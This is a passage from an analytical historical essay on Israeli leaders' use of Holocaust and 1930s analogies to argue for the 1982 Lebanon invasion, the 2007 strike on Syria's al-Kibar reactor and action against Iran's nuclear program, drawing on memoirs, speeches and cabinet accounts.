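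Defenders of the raid reply that it delayed Iraq's nuclear program. The Jerusalem Post's *Striking Osirak* concedes that the doubters in Begin's government were right to expect Iraq to rebuild, but argues that the delay lasted until the Gulf War of January 1991. Ford puts the delay at five to ten years or more. Dick Cheney, the American defense secretary during that war, praised the Israelis for making his job much easier.

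Losing the reactor could have slowed Iraq down while also making Saddam more determined. Whether the delay was worth that risk depends on what he would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence suggests that he was less committed in 1981 than Begin believed, but it cannot show that he would have stayed that way with a working reactor and a hot cell. The delay was valuable mainly because Saddam's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 led to a war and then to intrusive inspections that dismantled what he had built. Nobody in Begin's cabinet could have planned on that. Peres had warned Begin in a letter four weeks before the raid that trying to prevent an Iraqi bomb might instead spur Iraq to build one.

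## Begin's use of the same comparisons in Lebanon, 1982

In June 1982, a year after the raid on Osirak, Israel invaded Lebanon to drive out the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). The PLO had thousands of fighters, and its rockets and artillery could reach towns in northern Israel, but it had no nuclear program and no means of destroying the state. Begin nevertheless described it in the terms he had used for Saddam's reactor.

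Begin had made such comparisons for years. In March 1978 Palestinian gunmen seized two buses on Israel's coastal road, and 37 Israelis died. Begin told reporters that the attackers "are Nazis, and perpetrated a Nazi deed", as Starman records. Israel responded with a limited operation that stopped at the Litani River in southern Lebanon. In 1982 Begin used the same language during the siege of Beirut, so one can tell little from his language alone about how much force he would use.

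### "The alternative is Treblinka"

In December 1981, Ariel Sharon, who had become defense minister that summer, brought the cabinet a plan to invade Lebanon. An American-brokered ceasefire with the PLO had been in force since July, and ministers feared that the plan would lead to war with Syria, which had troops in Lebanon. In April 1982, after a gunman killed an Israeli official in Paris, five ministers opposed an invasion and Begin postponed it. At a later meeting, seven opposed it.

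On 3 June gunmen shot Shlomo Argov, Israel's ambassador in London. They belonged to the group led by Abu Nidal, an enemy of the PLO. When an intelligence officer pointed this out, Rafael Eitan, still chief of staff, replied, "Abu Nidal, Abu Schmidal. We have to strike at the PLO."

When the cabinet met at Begin's residence on 5 June, he reminded the ministers how much they had all done to prevent loss of life, and said that Israel had no choice but to fight. "Believe me, the alternative is Treblinka," he told them, naming a camp in occupied Poland where the Nazis murdered hundreds of thousands of Jews. Starman takes the remark from a book that Arye Naor, Begin's cabinet secretary, published in 1986, when everyone knew how badly the war had gone. Naor's account is still better evidence than the recollections of the Osirak debates, because it reports what Begin said in a closed meeting before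 ministers voted.

It is unclear whether Begin's reference to Treblinka persuaded any ministers. They had worried about Syria and about timing, and the comparison addressed neither concern, though it may have made both seem petty. They also had other reasons to change their minds, since someone had just tried to kill an Israeli ambassador and the operation, as described to them, was modest. Sharon said that it would take 48 hours, leave Beirut alone and avoid the Syrians. President Reagan had written to ask for restraint. According to Shalom (2022), in *The American Israeli Dialogue*, Begin told the ministers that Israel could not agree, then repeated that the aim was to advance only 40 kilometers. He gave Reagan the same figure the next day in a letter that appears in Jewish Virtual Library's *Menachem Begin Administration*.

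The army passed that line within days and reached the outskirts of Beirut on 13 June. Starman, relying on the Israeli journalists Ze'ev Schiff and Ehud Ya'ari, writes that Sharon hid the real plan from the cabinet, which ended up approving moves the army had already made. Sharon always denied deceiving anyone. On this account, Begin's attempt at securitization won his audience's consent to a small war, and the emergency action then broke free of the usual rules because ministers did not know what was happening. In the process the Copenhagen School describes, by contrast, the audience accepts the exceptional measure.

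Sharon and Shamir also had a motive unrelated to the Holocaust. Both connected the war to Israel's hold on the West Bank, the Palestinian territory it had occupied since 1967. Shamir said that the defense of the West Bank "starts in West Beirut".

### Beirut as Berlin

By August Israeli forces had surrounded the PLO in West Beirut and cut off water, electricity and food, while Philip Habib, Reagan's envoy, negotiated the fighters' departure. In a letter thanking Reagan for birthday greetings, Begin said he felt like a prime minister commanding "a valiant army facing 'Berlin'", where Hitler and his henchmen hid in a bunker among innocent civilians. Time's *When Push Comes to Shove* quotes the letter and says Begin sent it the day before the assault on West Beirut, which Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1982) places on 4 August. An Israeli newspaper printed the comparison on its front page on 3 August,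 so Begin may have written the letter slightly earlier than Time reported.

Begin mentioned the civilians in Beirut and compared them to Berliners in 1945, whose presence had not stopped the Allies from attacking. The comparison also made Habib's efforts to negotiate the PLO's departure from Beirut look absurd, since nobody would have offered Hitler safe passage out of Berlin.

On the evening of the assault, within days of telling Reagan that he was facing Hitler, Begin told visiting American Jewish fund-raisers that no neighboring state could threaten Israel. "Jordan cannot attack us. Syria cannot attack us," he said, according to JTA's *Begin Says the Fighting Will Soon Be Over*. He added that Egypt was keeping the peace treaty, and he hoped that the land might now have forty years of quiet, as in the Bible.

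Israel bombarded West Beirut again on 12 August, for 14 hours. Reagan telephoned Begin and wrote in his *Diary Entry* (1982) for that day, "I used the word holocaust deliberately." He also wrote that he had told Begin the symbol of the war was becoming a picture of a baby with its arms blown off. Begin called back twenty minutes later to say he had ordered an end to the barrage. A White House statement in the Reagan Library (1982) said that the attack had halted Habib's talks "when they were at the point of success".

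The talks resumed, and from 21 August more than 14,000 Palestinian and Syrian fighters left Beirut under an agreement that Israel accepted. Begin let the men he had compared to Hitler's circle leave by sea. Either he had never thought the comparison ruled out a settlement, or American pressure led him to accept one anyway.

### The argument from 1936

Begin gave his fullest defense of the war on 8 August, in an address at Israel's National Defense College, later printed under the title *Prime Minister Menachem Begin*. He distinguished wars that a country fights because it has no alternative from wars that it chooses. His main example of a war worth choosing was the one France could have started in March 1936, when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, a part of western Germany that treaties required him to keep demilitarized. France had the stronger army. Begin argued that a French attack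 would have finished Nazi power and prevented the world war, but France waited and later had no choice but to fight.

Applying the distinction to Israel, he said that the wars others had forced on it, in 1948 and 1973, had killed many more Israelis than the wars it had chosen, in 1956 and 1967. He concluded that a nation had no moral duty to wait until its back was to the sea. He counted Lebanon among the wars of choice and acknowledged that the PLO had threatened the lives of Israelis but not the existence of the state.

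Begin's acknowledgment in the speech that Israel had a choice is hard to reconcile with what he had told the cabinet nine weeks earlier, that the alternative to war was Treblinka, which would have left Israel no choice. The speech is the more careful of the two statements. In it, Begin gave up the claim of an existential threat but kept the Nazi comparison.

The argument for preventive war does not strictly require an existential threat. Suppose a war now would do harm C, a later war would do greater harm L, and fighting now would reduce the chance of the later war from p to q. Fighting now is then worthwhile if (p − q) × L is greater than C. Anyone looking back at 1936 knows that the later war came, so p is 1, and Begin assumed that a French attack would have made q zero. With those values, a French war in 1936 looks worthwhile as long as it would have done less harm than the later war.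 A government deciding today does not know p or q and cannot learn them from the example of 1936.

The inference applies to a present enemy only if he intends a much larger war whatever anyone offers him. He must also be weak now but likely to grow strong, because otherwise there is no harm in waiting. And an attack must remove the danger without creating another one, and do less harm than any other way of removing it.

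Begin's comparison of the PLO to Nazi Germany was strongest on intention. The PLO's charter called for the elimination of Israel, and its members had killed Israeli civilians for years. But Germany in 1936 was a great industrial power that was rearming fast, while the PLO depended on refugee camps in a country it did not govern. It could become more dangerous, but it could hardly become an army capable of conquering Israel. Iraq's reactor fit the comparison much better, because a bomb would have changed what Saddam could do.

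Hindsight also hides how the Rhineland looked to French ministers. Their generals greatly overestimated German strength and told them that a response would require mobilization. Hitler offered new peace pacts on the day his troops marched in. France had also used force against Germany in 1923, when it occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial center, to enforce reparations payments. The occupation angered Germans, helped the nationalists and ended in withdrawal. Begin may still have been right that France should have attacked, but he attributed to its leaders a certainty that nobody had at the time.

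If France had attacked Germany in 1936 and succeeded, nobody would know what the attack had prevented. People would remember the French dead and the invasion of Germany, and some would call the war a blunder. Leaders invoke 1936 because catastrophe followed, so it is not representative of the times when someone urged war before an enemy grew stronger. German generals made that argument about Russia in 1914, and their advice helped bring about the kind of war Begin wanted to prevent.

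Begin's Israeli examples have a similar weakness. Egypt and Syria attacked in 1973 largely to recover land that Israel had taken in 1967. The war of choice in 1967, in which fewer Israelis died, helped cause the war of no alternative in 1973, so comparing their casualties does not show that choosing war saves lives.

### "Hitler is already dead"

The novelist Amos Oz had answered Begin before the Berlin letter, in an open letter published in the newspaper *Yediot Aharonot* on 21 June under a headline telling the prime minister that Hitler was already dead. Oz wrote that he too had lost family to the Nazis and often felt a dull pain at not having killed Hitler with his own hands, but that no number of dead Arabs would heal that wound. Hitler, he wrote, "is not in hiding in Nabatea, in Sidon, or in Beirut". He saw in Begin an urge to revive Hitler in order to kill him again every day, and thought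 that a poet might express this urge but that it was dangerous in a statesman.

Oz objected that a war against substitutes for Hitler has no natural end, because winning it does not satisfy the wish behind it. He did not dispute how many rockets the PLO had. Starman takes much the same view and treats the invasion as a fantasy of revenge. This psychological diagnosis, made from a distance, leaves little room for Sharon's and Shamir's calculations about Syria, Lebanon and the West Bank. Oz's reading fits the letter to Reagan better than the war as a whole.

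On 6 August Shlomo Schmelzman, a survivor of the Warsaw Ghetto and the Buchenwald concentration camp, began a hunger strike on the grounds of Yad Vashem, the national Holocaust memorial in Jerusalem. He was protesting against the war and the use of the Holocaust to justify it. His protest, like Samuel Pisar's warning after Osirak, shows that Holocaust survivors did not all draw the same conclusions as Begin.

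There was opposition inside the army too. In July Colonel Eli Geva, who commanded an elite armored brigade, asked to be relieved because he would not take part in an attack on Beirut. When Begin asked him why, he said he could see children through his binoculars. The army discharged him but did not court-martial him. About 100,000 people attended a peace rally in early July, while the fighting continued. The public evidently kept debating the war despite the Nazi comparisons, but the cabinet lacked the facts it needed for a debate, and the comparisons could not supply them.

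Some opponents compared Israel's own conduct to that of the Nazis. Yeshayahu Leibowitz, a prominent Israeli professor, called the campaign a "Judeo-Nazi policy". This described the siege as poorly as Begin's comparisons did, but Begin's own loose use of the Holocaust left him in a weak position to object. Starman notes that few Israelis went as far as Leibowitz.

Begin's defenders could point to real attacks. PLO shelling in July 1981 had killed six people in northern Israel, and the government regarded attacks on Israelis anywhere as breaches of the ceasefire that followed. Begin had also given a more reasonable version of his comparison in a 1977 interview, when he said that the helplessness of the Jews had encouraged their murderers, and that a cruel man who meets no resistance "doesn't know any limits". On that view, the PLO resembled the Nazis in its readiness to kill Jews wherever it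 could do so safely, and its weakness as an army did not matter. This is a serious argument for striking back at people who kill civilians, but it does not show how far to go. It would have supported both the 40-kilometer operation and the siege.

Other supporters of the war said that the world had lost its right to judge Israel when it stood by during the Holocaust. Begin told the London *Times* that a paper which had supported the Munich agreement should be careful about preaching morality to a small nation. The paper's shameful record in 1938 had no bearing on whether Israel should shell Beirut.

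### What the war did to the comparison

JTA's *Begin* reports another speech to American fund-raisers, in which Begin said that the war had ensured peace for the foreseeable future and that children in Galilee could go to school without fear. He conceded that unforeseen tragedies "mar great events".

On 14 September 1982 a bomb killed Bashir Gemayel, the Christian militia leader whom Israel had helped to become Lebanon's president-elect. Israeli troops entered West Beirut and let his followers, the Phalangists, into the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps, where they massacred civilians. Israeli intelligence estimated that they murdered between 700 and 800 people, while the Palestinian Red Cross put the number above 2,000. About 400,000 Israelis demonstrated for an inquiry. In February 1983 a state commission under Yitzhak Kahan, the chief justice, found the army indirectly responsible and recommended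 that Sharon be removed as defense minister. Begin resigned that September. Israel did not achieve peace with Lebanon, and its troops stayed in the south until 2000, fighting Hezbollah, a Shiite movement that formed in response to the invasion.

Begin was still defending the decision to invade Lebanon in June 1983, three months before he resigned. According to *The Twelfth Fourteenth Session of the Tenth Knesset* (1983), he told Israel's parliament that the opposition was trying to give the impression that Israel had committed aggression. He also opposed another commission of inquiry, arguing that the government had adopted the Kahan Commission's conclusions.

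The war gave Israelis an example to cite against any leader who compared a new enemy to Hitler, but it did not discredit Holocaust analogies in general. According to Lustick, the view of the Holocaust as a template for Jewish life became dominant in the same decade. When Benjamin Netanyahu later compared Iran to 1938 Germany, he could point to a nuclear program, which Begin could not do in Lebanon.

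Starman finds that the war and its aftermath divided Israelis over what the Holocaust required of them. During the Palestinian uprising that began in 1987, the army stopped its Holocaust courses for soldiers because of their effect on morale. Some soldiers came out of the courses supporting Meir Kahane, a rabbi who wanted to expel the Arabs, and others came out refusing to serve in the occupied territories.

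## Olmert and the Syrian reactor, 2007: a strike without the public language

Israel destroyed the al-Kibar reactor in eastern Syria on 6 September 2007, and its governments did not admit to the strike for more than ten years. The prime minister, Ehud Olmert, held no press conference and did not warn the public of a second Holocaust. A government can therefore launch a preventive strike without first telling its citizens they face annihilation. Olmert and his colleagues did talk about survival in private, as their memoirs and interviews show.

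### The discovery

In 2006, Israeli military intelligence began to suspect that a large, isolated building near the Euphrates was a nuclear reactor. *When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor* (Wertman, 2022) reports that Meir Dagan, the head of the Mossad, dismissed the suspicion because he thought Syria lacked the skill to build one. Dagan was slower than his colleagues to see this threat, even though he had the photograph of his grandfather on his office wall.

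In early March 2007, Mossad agents copied the computer of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, while he was in Vienna. *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012) reports that they found about three dozen photographs taken inside the building. The pictures showed North Korean workers and a plutonium reactor like the one at Yongbyon in North Korea.

Olmert had a small team of experts check the findings. The team concluded that the finished reactor would pose an existential threat and that Israel should destroy it without delay. Olmert agreed. Wertman, who interviewed him and used his memoir, gives two reasons: nobody could predict how Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would behave with a bomb, and a nuclear-armed Syria would make the region less stable. Both reasons would hold even if Assad did not want to destroy Israel. In 2011, while Israel was still silent about the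 raid, Olmert told the court at his corruption trial about an unnamed "piece of information" whose weight "at the existential level, was of an unprecedented scale".

Olmert was also trying to negotiate with Assad. In February 2007 he asked Turkey's prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, to find out whether Assad would open secret peace talks, and in April Erdogan reported that he would. Seven weeks after the strike, Olmert asked Erdogan to try again, and indirect talks began in February 2008. Olmert thought Israel could not live with the reactor Assad had built, but he was still willing to negotiate with him, which someone who saw Assad as Hitler would have considered useless or worse.

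### The request to Bush

Olmert first asked the United States to carry out the strike. "George, I'm asking you to bomb the compound," he told President George W. Bush by telephone, according to Bush's memoir, as quoted by the Israeli news site Ynet. Olmert thought Syria would be less likely to retaliate against the United States than against Israel, and that an American strike would also warn Iran. Most of the Israeli general staff disagreed and wanted Israel to act alone.

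American intelligence agencies confirmed that the building was a reactor but found no plant for extracting its plutonium and no work on a warhead. According to the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), they believed the reactor was for weapons because they could think of no other use for it, but the physical evidence supported only "low confidence" in that conclusion. Bush, who had gone to war in Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist, told Olmert that he could not justify attacking a sovereign nation unless his agencies called the reactor a weapons program. On 13 July he proposed diplomatic pressure on Assad to dismantle it.

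In Bush's account, which Makovsky quotes, Olmert replied that the matter "hits at the very serious nerves of this country". In his own account, Olmert said that Israel "cannot live with a Syrian nuclear reactor". According to The Times of Israel's *Olmert struck Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007 immediately after Bush refused*, Elliott Abrams, then a deputy national security adviser, remembered Olmert saying that Israel would act against the reactor if Bush would not. None of these accounts mentions the Holocaust, though Olmert may have had it in mind when he spoke of nerves.

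One of the American officials at the 2008 briefing said that Israel had considered a Syrian nuclear capability "an existential threat". A State Department cable published by Scoop (2008) explained the strike in the same way. Israelis had presumably used the phrase, or something close to it, when the two governments discussed what to do about the reactor.

In securitization theory's terms, Olmert's American audience took the threat seriously but refused the exceptional measure. Bush wanted the reactor gone and did not try to stop Israel from bombing it. But his threshold probability was higher than Olmert's. He wanted evidence of a weapons program, while for Olmert the reactor was enough. The difference need not have come from memories of genocide, because Syria borders Israel and Bush was deciding after the failure in Iraq.

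Olmert opposed diplomacy because he feared that Assad would stall until the reactor was "hot" (fueled and running), after which bombing it might contaminate the Euphrates. Several of the American officials who drafted Bush's options shared this practical concern, so Olmert did not need the example of Munich to reject negotiations.

### Barak's case for delay

Ehud Barak, a former prime minister and Israel's most decorated soldier, became defense minister in June. Olmert had already asked his opinion about the reactor in April, and Barak recalls in *When Israel Struck Syria's Reactor* (Barak 2022) that he answered, "We must destroy it." But he disliked both of the plans he found at the ministry. One was a massive air attack that would surely destroy the reactor but might start a war with Syria and Hezbollah. The other was quiet enough to avoid a war but might leave the reactor standing. His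 staff told him that the reactor would not be hot for about three months, and he asked for a plan that would both destroy it and avoid a war.

Olmert, Dagan and the military leadership wanted to strike within weeks. On 1 August a general began reading the army's recommendation to the security cabinet, the group of senior ministers that must approve any action likely to lead to war. Barak ordered him to stop, because officers were supposed to clear such recommendations with the defense minister. Olmert took the general's notes and read them out himself. A week later, in Wertman's account, Olmert told the ministers that a war with Syria was a risk worth taking because the threat was existential.

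Barak remembers a more frightened discussion that month. He writes that Olmert and several others described a "doomsday scenario" in which news of the plan leaked, the reactor started up and Syria rushed to build a bomb, while panicked Israelis fled abroad and the state seemed close to collapse. Barak says he asked whether they should all pack and flee to North Africa and Eastern Europe, and reminded them that Israel was the strongest country in the region. Four years earlier, in Ynet's *Israel confirms attacking Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007*, he had said that he "didn't like the apocalyptic discussion" and that it had come from Olmert.

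Barak was answering Wertman's article, and he resented Olmert's memoir, so he may have exaggerated the panic. But Wertman, who is much kinder to Olmert, also describes him as citing an existential threat, so ministers probably heard that argument before they voted.

Barak's case got an angry hearing. Shaul Mofaz, a deputy prime minister and former chief of staff, took his side and asked the others, "Are you crazy? Is it a replay of the last Lebanon war?" The historical comparison that mattered in this debate was with that war, a year earlier. In July 2006 the cabinet had approved an attack on Hezbollah's missiles within hours of a border raid, without understanding that it was starting a war. The raid did not threaten the state's survival, but doubters still kept quiet because the decision seemed urgent. Barak writes that one participant later told him, "It seemed that you acted improperly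 if you raised doubts."

In 2007 Barak's opponents attacked his motives. A commission of inquiry was about to report on the Lebanon war, and Olmert suspected that Barak was waiting for the report to force Olmert out so that Barak could lead the strike himself. Barak stood to gain, since a June poll had Olmert's party falling from 29 seats to 11 and Barak's rising from 19 to 29. Eliezer Shkedi, the air force commander, found it hard to believe that Barak would play politics with an existential threat. In the published accounts, no one seems to have accused Barak of being willing to let the country be destroyed, a suspicion Begin had raised about Peres in 1981.

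Barak's record as a soldier protected him, and perhaps so did a habit he describes as a joke. He began his remarks by promising, "This reactor has to be destroyed! And it will be!", before moving on to what he called the serious discussion. He could argue at length about the plan because he had already endorsed its aim.

Barak's opponents had good reason to hurry, because Israel's atomic energy committee estimated that bombing a running reactor would endanger millions of people living along the Euphrates. In Makovsky's account, Barak told ministers that a careful attack soon after the reactor started up would not contaminate the river. Barak insists that he never proposed waiting that long and was only asking what Israel would have done if it had discovered the reactor later.

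By early September the air force had a smaller, quieter plan. Barak takes credit for it, but Shkedi, interviewed by Limor (2018) in *We can only rely on ourselves*, says his own staff developed it and that he showed it to the political leadership in mid-July. Israel did not use the plans under consideration in June, and the ministers who envisioned doomsday did not get the immediate strike they wanted.

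### The vote, the strike and the silence

On 4 September the Israeli embassy in Washington reported that an American journalist was asking about a Syrian reactor. The security cabinet met the next day and approved the strike with no votes against. Avi Dichter, the internal security minister, abstained because he wanted the whole security cabinet to choose the method and timing, rather than leave them to Olmert, Barak and the foreign minister, Tzipi Livni. Those three chose the quieter plan as soon as the others had left. Eight aircraft destroyed the reactor that night, killing at least ten workers and perhaps as many as three dozen.

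Olmert kept quiet because he hoped to avoid a war. Assad had hidden the reactor from international inspectors, and psychologists who had studied him for the Israeli army thought he might let the attack pass if Israel did not humiliate him by claiming it. Israeli officials spoke of leaving him a "zone of denial". Syria announced that it had driven off Israeli aircraft, and it did not retaliate. Two months later, Brookings' *Iran the Lesson of September 6* called such discretion from an Israeli government unheard of in recent history.

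Olmert's popularity had collapsed after the 2006 Lebanon war. In The Jerusalem Post's *Olmert Unbound*, he says many people told him that disclosing the raid could help him greatly, but he notes that Syria had 600 missiles aimed at Israel. Begin had claimed his raid openly, three weeks before an election. Olmert needed public approval at least as much, but he stayed silent because any public explanation, whether or not it invoked the Holocaust, could have provoked Assad.

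### The photograph of Auschwitz

Wertman, Makovsky and Barak do not report anyone invoking the Holocaust in the 2007 deliberations. The nearest thing to it came in 2008, when Shkedi retired as air force commander and gave Israel's political and military leaders a photograph of three Israeli F-15s flying over Auschwitz. His inscription on each copy ended with the words "remember, never forget, and rely only on ourselves." Limor writes that this was the lesson Shkedi had drawn from the Syrian raid. Shkedi said in 2018 that the raid was part of making sure "that what happened in the past never happens again."

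Shkedi was among the officers who had opposed asking the Americans to bomb the reactor, so the lesson about self-reliance may have influenced his advice at the time. If so, it did not persuade Olmert, who asked Bush anyway and turned to an Israeli strike only after Bush refused. Somebody may have spoken of the Holocaust in the cabinet, since the published accounts depend on what participants chose to remember. But Barak was trying to show that Olmert had been overwrought, and reporting a reference to the gas chambers would have helped him.

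### How officials described the raid in 2018

On 21 March 2018, Israel acknowledged the strike. The military said the operation had removed "an emerging existential threat to Israel and to the entire region", according to The Defense Post's *Israel admits 2007 air strike on 'nuclear reactor' in Deir Ezzor, Syria*. The chief of staff, Gadi Eisenkot, said Israel would not tolerate construction that could pose such a threat. He called this the message of 1981, 2007 and the future, according to DW's *Israel admits bombing Syria 'nuclear site' in 2007*.

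Much of this was addressed to Iran. Shephard Media's *Israel says 2007 Syria strike message to enemies* quotes a Twitter post by Yisrael Katz, the intelligence minister, saying that Israel would never allow nuclear weapons to "countries like Iran who threaten its existence". Benjamin Netanyahu, by then prime minister, was more restrained. *PM Netanyahu statement on 2007 Deir ez-Zor operation* (2018), from the Israeli Prime Minister's Office, says only that Israel's consistent policy was to prevent its enemies from acquiring nuclear weapons, and mentions neither the Holocaust nor a threat to Israel's existence.

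What the ministers, Olmert and Barak said in spring 2018 is weak evidence of what people thought in 2007, because the ministers wanted to warn a new enemy and Olmert and Barak were both promoting memoirs. The American briefing is better evidence that Israelis had considered the reactor an existential threat. Officials gave it within eight months of the strike, and they had no stake in the quarrel between Olmert and Barak.

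### Why the public heard nothing

One explanation is that leaders can decide to strike without speaking of annihilation, and need such language only when they have a public to persuade. In 2007 secrecy was essential and voters had no say, so Olmert did not address them. Once Israel had admitted the raid and wanted to deter Iran, officials spoke freely of existential threats.

But Olmert used this language in the closed cabinet, and his government apparently used it with the Americans. Both times, he needed the listeners' agreement. The explanation can hold if "public" includes any audience whose consent a leader still needs, but then the language may matter to secret decisions as well.

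The other explanation is that the ministers already shared the premise. By 2007 the rule Begin had announced after Osirak was a quarter of a century old. Six ministers had voted against Begin in October 1980, but in 2007 the argument was over when and how to strike. Even the main dissenter had called for the reactor's destruction as soon as he heard of it, so nobody had to make a speech about survival to establish that it should be destroyed. Olmert's doomsday talk also fits this explanation, because he used it on the question of timing, where ministers did disagree.

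This second explanation fits the published accounts better, but those accounts are biased in its favor because memoirists and journalists were more likely to report quarrels than a calm discussion of whether Israel could deter a nuclear-armed Assad. The minutes of the first meetings in the spring of 2007 and the report of Olmert's expert team would be more useful. If they show that officials estimated how likely Assad was to use a bomb, weighed deterrence and then decided that a strike was worth the risk, the decision rested on those estimates, and the talk of survival was mainly for persuading others. If nobody asked such questions, officials had accepted the premise, and with it the case for a strike, before the discussion began.

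A draft of the speech Olmert would have given if Syria had retaliated would also help, if his aides wrote one. He had to prepare for a war that would have ended the silence within hours and forced him to tell Israelis why missiles were falling on them. The draft would show whether he meant to talk about the reactor or the Holocaust.

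## Netanyahu's campaign against Iran's program, 2006 to 2015

While Olmert kept silent about the Syrian reactor, he and other Israeli politicians spoke often about Iran. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group had revealed that Iran was building a plant at Natanz to enrich uranium, which means raising the proportion of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Such a plant can make fuel for power stations or, with further enrichment, material for a bomb. Iran said it wanted only the fuel. Benjamin Netanyahu, who led the opposition from 2006 and the government from 2009, said that Iran was preparing to destroy Israel and repeatedly compared it to Nazi Germany, but Israel did not bomb Iran in those years.

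### "It's 1938"

Iranians elected Mahmoud Ahmadinejad president in June 2005. That October he told a conference in Tehran that Israel should be "wiped off the map", in the usual English translation. Some translators prefer "must vanish from the arena of time", which could describe a collapse rather than an attack. In December he publicly denied the Holocaust, and a year later his government brought prominent Holocaust deniers to Tehran. In *Fear and Insecurity*, a doctoral thesis on how Israeli leaders talked about Iran, Leslie (2019) cites an Israeli journalist who considered Ahmadinejad a public relations victory for Israel because he openly expressed views that Israeli politicians had long attributed to Iran.

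In a speech in Los Angeles on 13 November 2006, Netanyahu repeatedly told about 5,000 delegates from North American Jewish organizations that it was 1938 and Iran was Germany, according to Jewish Journal. He said that Iran planned to build 25 nuclear weapons a year, and that he had been warning world leaders for a decade but "nobody seems to care very strongly". If someone announces that he will exterminate you, he said, "believe him and stop him." Begin had drawn the same lesson from the Holocaust a month before the Osirak raid.

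By choosing 1938, Netanyahu made claims about both Iran's intentions and everyone else's indifference. He also implied that stopping Iran would become harder with time, as Begin had argued about 1936. He did not commit to a method. The next day he listed several options on Army Radio, and The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's goals are global* (2006) quotes him as saying that Israel must hold President Bush to his promises. At this stage he used the comparison mostly to demand American action.

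Prime Minister Olmert told the same assembly that it would be "an unbearable sin to future generations" to let Iran obtain nuclear weapons (*Speech to the United Jewish Communities General assembly in Los Angeles*, Olmert, 2006). JTA's *Between sessions and schmoozing, harsh warnings about Israel's future* reported that his rival Netanyahu made some of the same points in "a more bellicose tone".

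In 2007 the writers Yossi Klein Halevi and Michael Oren observed that mainstream politicians had rarely invoked the Holocaust since Begin's time, and that Iran had brought it back to the center of Israeli debate. That seems to conflict with Lustick's finding that one reading of the Holocaust had dominated Israeli life since the 1980s. Both could be right if Israelis kept thinking about the Holocaust but their leaders stopped using it to argue for particular military decisions.

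### The Wannsee minutes and the Auschwitz letters

When Netanyahu became prime minister at the end of March 2009, he told *The Atlantic* that Iran's leaders were a "messianic apocalyptic cult" and that the nuclear age had not yet seen a fanatical government that might put its zealotry above its self-interest. He asked people who expected Iran to behave like other nuclear powers, "Can you take the risk?" This went beyond the comparison with 1938. The usual lesson of Munich is that firmness would have stopped Hitler, but Netanyahu was now suggesting that Iran's leaders might not mind being destroyed.

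Netanyahu addressed the United Nations General Assembly on 24 September 2009, a day after Ahmadinejad had spoken there. He held up the minutes of the Wannsee conference, at which senior Nazi officials had planned the murder of Europe's Jews, and then construction plans for Auschwitz, asking after each whether it was a lie. The official text, *Address by PM Netanyahu to the UN General Assembly* (2009), shows that he also named his wife's murdered relatives and asked the delegates who had stayed to hear Ahmadinejad, "Have you no shame?"

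In this part of the speech, Netanyahu was rebutting Ahmadinejad's Holocaust denial, and the documents proved his point. He then drew the analogy, saying that attacks on Jews eventually engulf others, that the struggle pitted "civilization against barbarism", and that Winston Churchill had complained of mankind's "unteachability", its habit of sleeping until danger is upon it. A man who denies a genocide may well want another, and Ahmadinejad had also called for Israel to disappear. But the Wannsee minutes record a plan by officials who had the means to carry it out, and Netanyahu had no comparable document from Tehran.

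On 5 March 2012, Netanyahu spoke in Washington to 13,000 supporters of the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobbying group, and cited letters from 1944 that he said he kept in his desk. In them, the World Jewish Congress asked the American government to bomb Auschwitz. The War Department replied that a raid would divert aircraft from operations elsewhere, would probably not work, and might provoke "even more vindictive action by the Germans". Opponents of attacking Iran were similarly saying that an attack would undermine existing efforts, would not work and would make Iran more vindictive. In *PM Netanyahu at AIPAC Conf 2012*, the official text, Netanyahu introduces the letters by saying that he has read these arguments before.

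The fear of provoking the Germans was absurd in 1944 because they were already murdering every Jew they could reach. Iran was doing nothing like that in 2012, and attacking it might provoke missile strikes on Israeli cities. The objection Netanyahu ridiculed was therefore reasonable, unless his listeners already believed that an Iranian bomb meant another Auschwitz.

The letters are better evidence that a friendly government may invent military reasons for not helping. JTA's *On Iran, Auschwitz is relevant* (2012), an opinion piece defending the comparison, notes that 127 American bombers struck a factory a few miles from the gas chambers on 20 August 1944, days after the War Department had claimed that its aircraft could not reach Auschwitz. Netanyahu was careful not to accuse President Barack Obama of the same thing. He said that "2012 is not 1944" and that the American government was different.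 But he concluded that Israel must remain the master of its fate and promised never to let his people "live in the shadow of annihilation".

### The red line

Netanyahu's best-known speech on Iran is probably the one he gave at the United Nations on 27 September 2012, when he held up a cartoon drawing of a bomb and drew a red line near the top. *PM Netanyahu's Speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York* (2012) argues that the world had to stop Iran while it was still enriching uranium. Netanyahu said that enriching enough uranium takes years and requires large plants that everyone can see, but that a detonator might be built in a few months in a workshop the size of a classroom, which nobody could be sure of finding. He said Iran would finish the medium stage of enrichment by the following spring or summer and could then have enough material for a bomb within months or even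 weeks.

Like Begin's case for hitting Osirak before it started up, this argument concerns the moment when an option disappears, and it does not depend on the Holocaust. Leaked intelligence documents showed that the Mossad did not believe Iran was working on a weapon while Netanyahu was shortening his public timetable. Leslie takes this as proof that Netanyahu was willing to exaggerate, but the accusation is partly answered by his argument at the UN that work on the weapon itself could start late and in secret. The documents are stronger evidence against what he had told AIPAC that March, when he ridiculed anyone who doubted that Iran's goal was a bomb.

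In the UN speech, Netanyahu also said that if the Western powers had drawn clear red lines in the 1930s, they might have stopped the Nazis without a world war. He predicted that Iran would back down if faced with a red line, as it had that year when the United States warned it not to close the Strait of Hormuz. But earlier in the speech he had quoted Bernard Lewis, a historian of the Middle East, as saying that for Iran's ayatollahs mutually assured destruction was "not a deterrent, it's an inducement".

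Iran's retreat from the line Netanyahu drew on his diagram suggests that its leaders did not welcome destruction. Netanyahu could have answered that they would be cautious until they had a weapon, because only then would dying achieve anything. That answer is consistent, but it means their caution so far could never count as evidence that they could be deterred.

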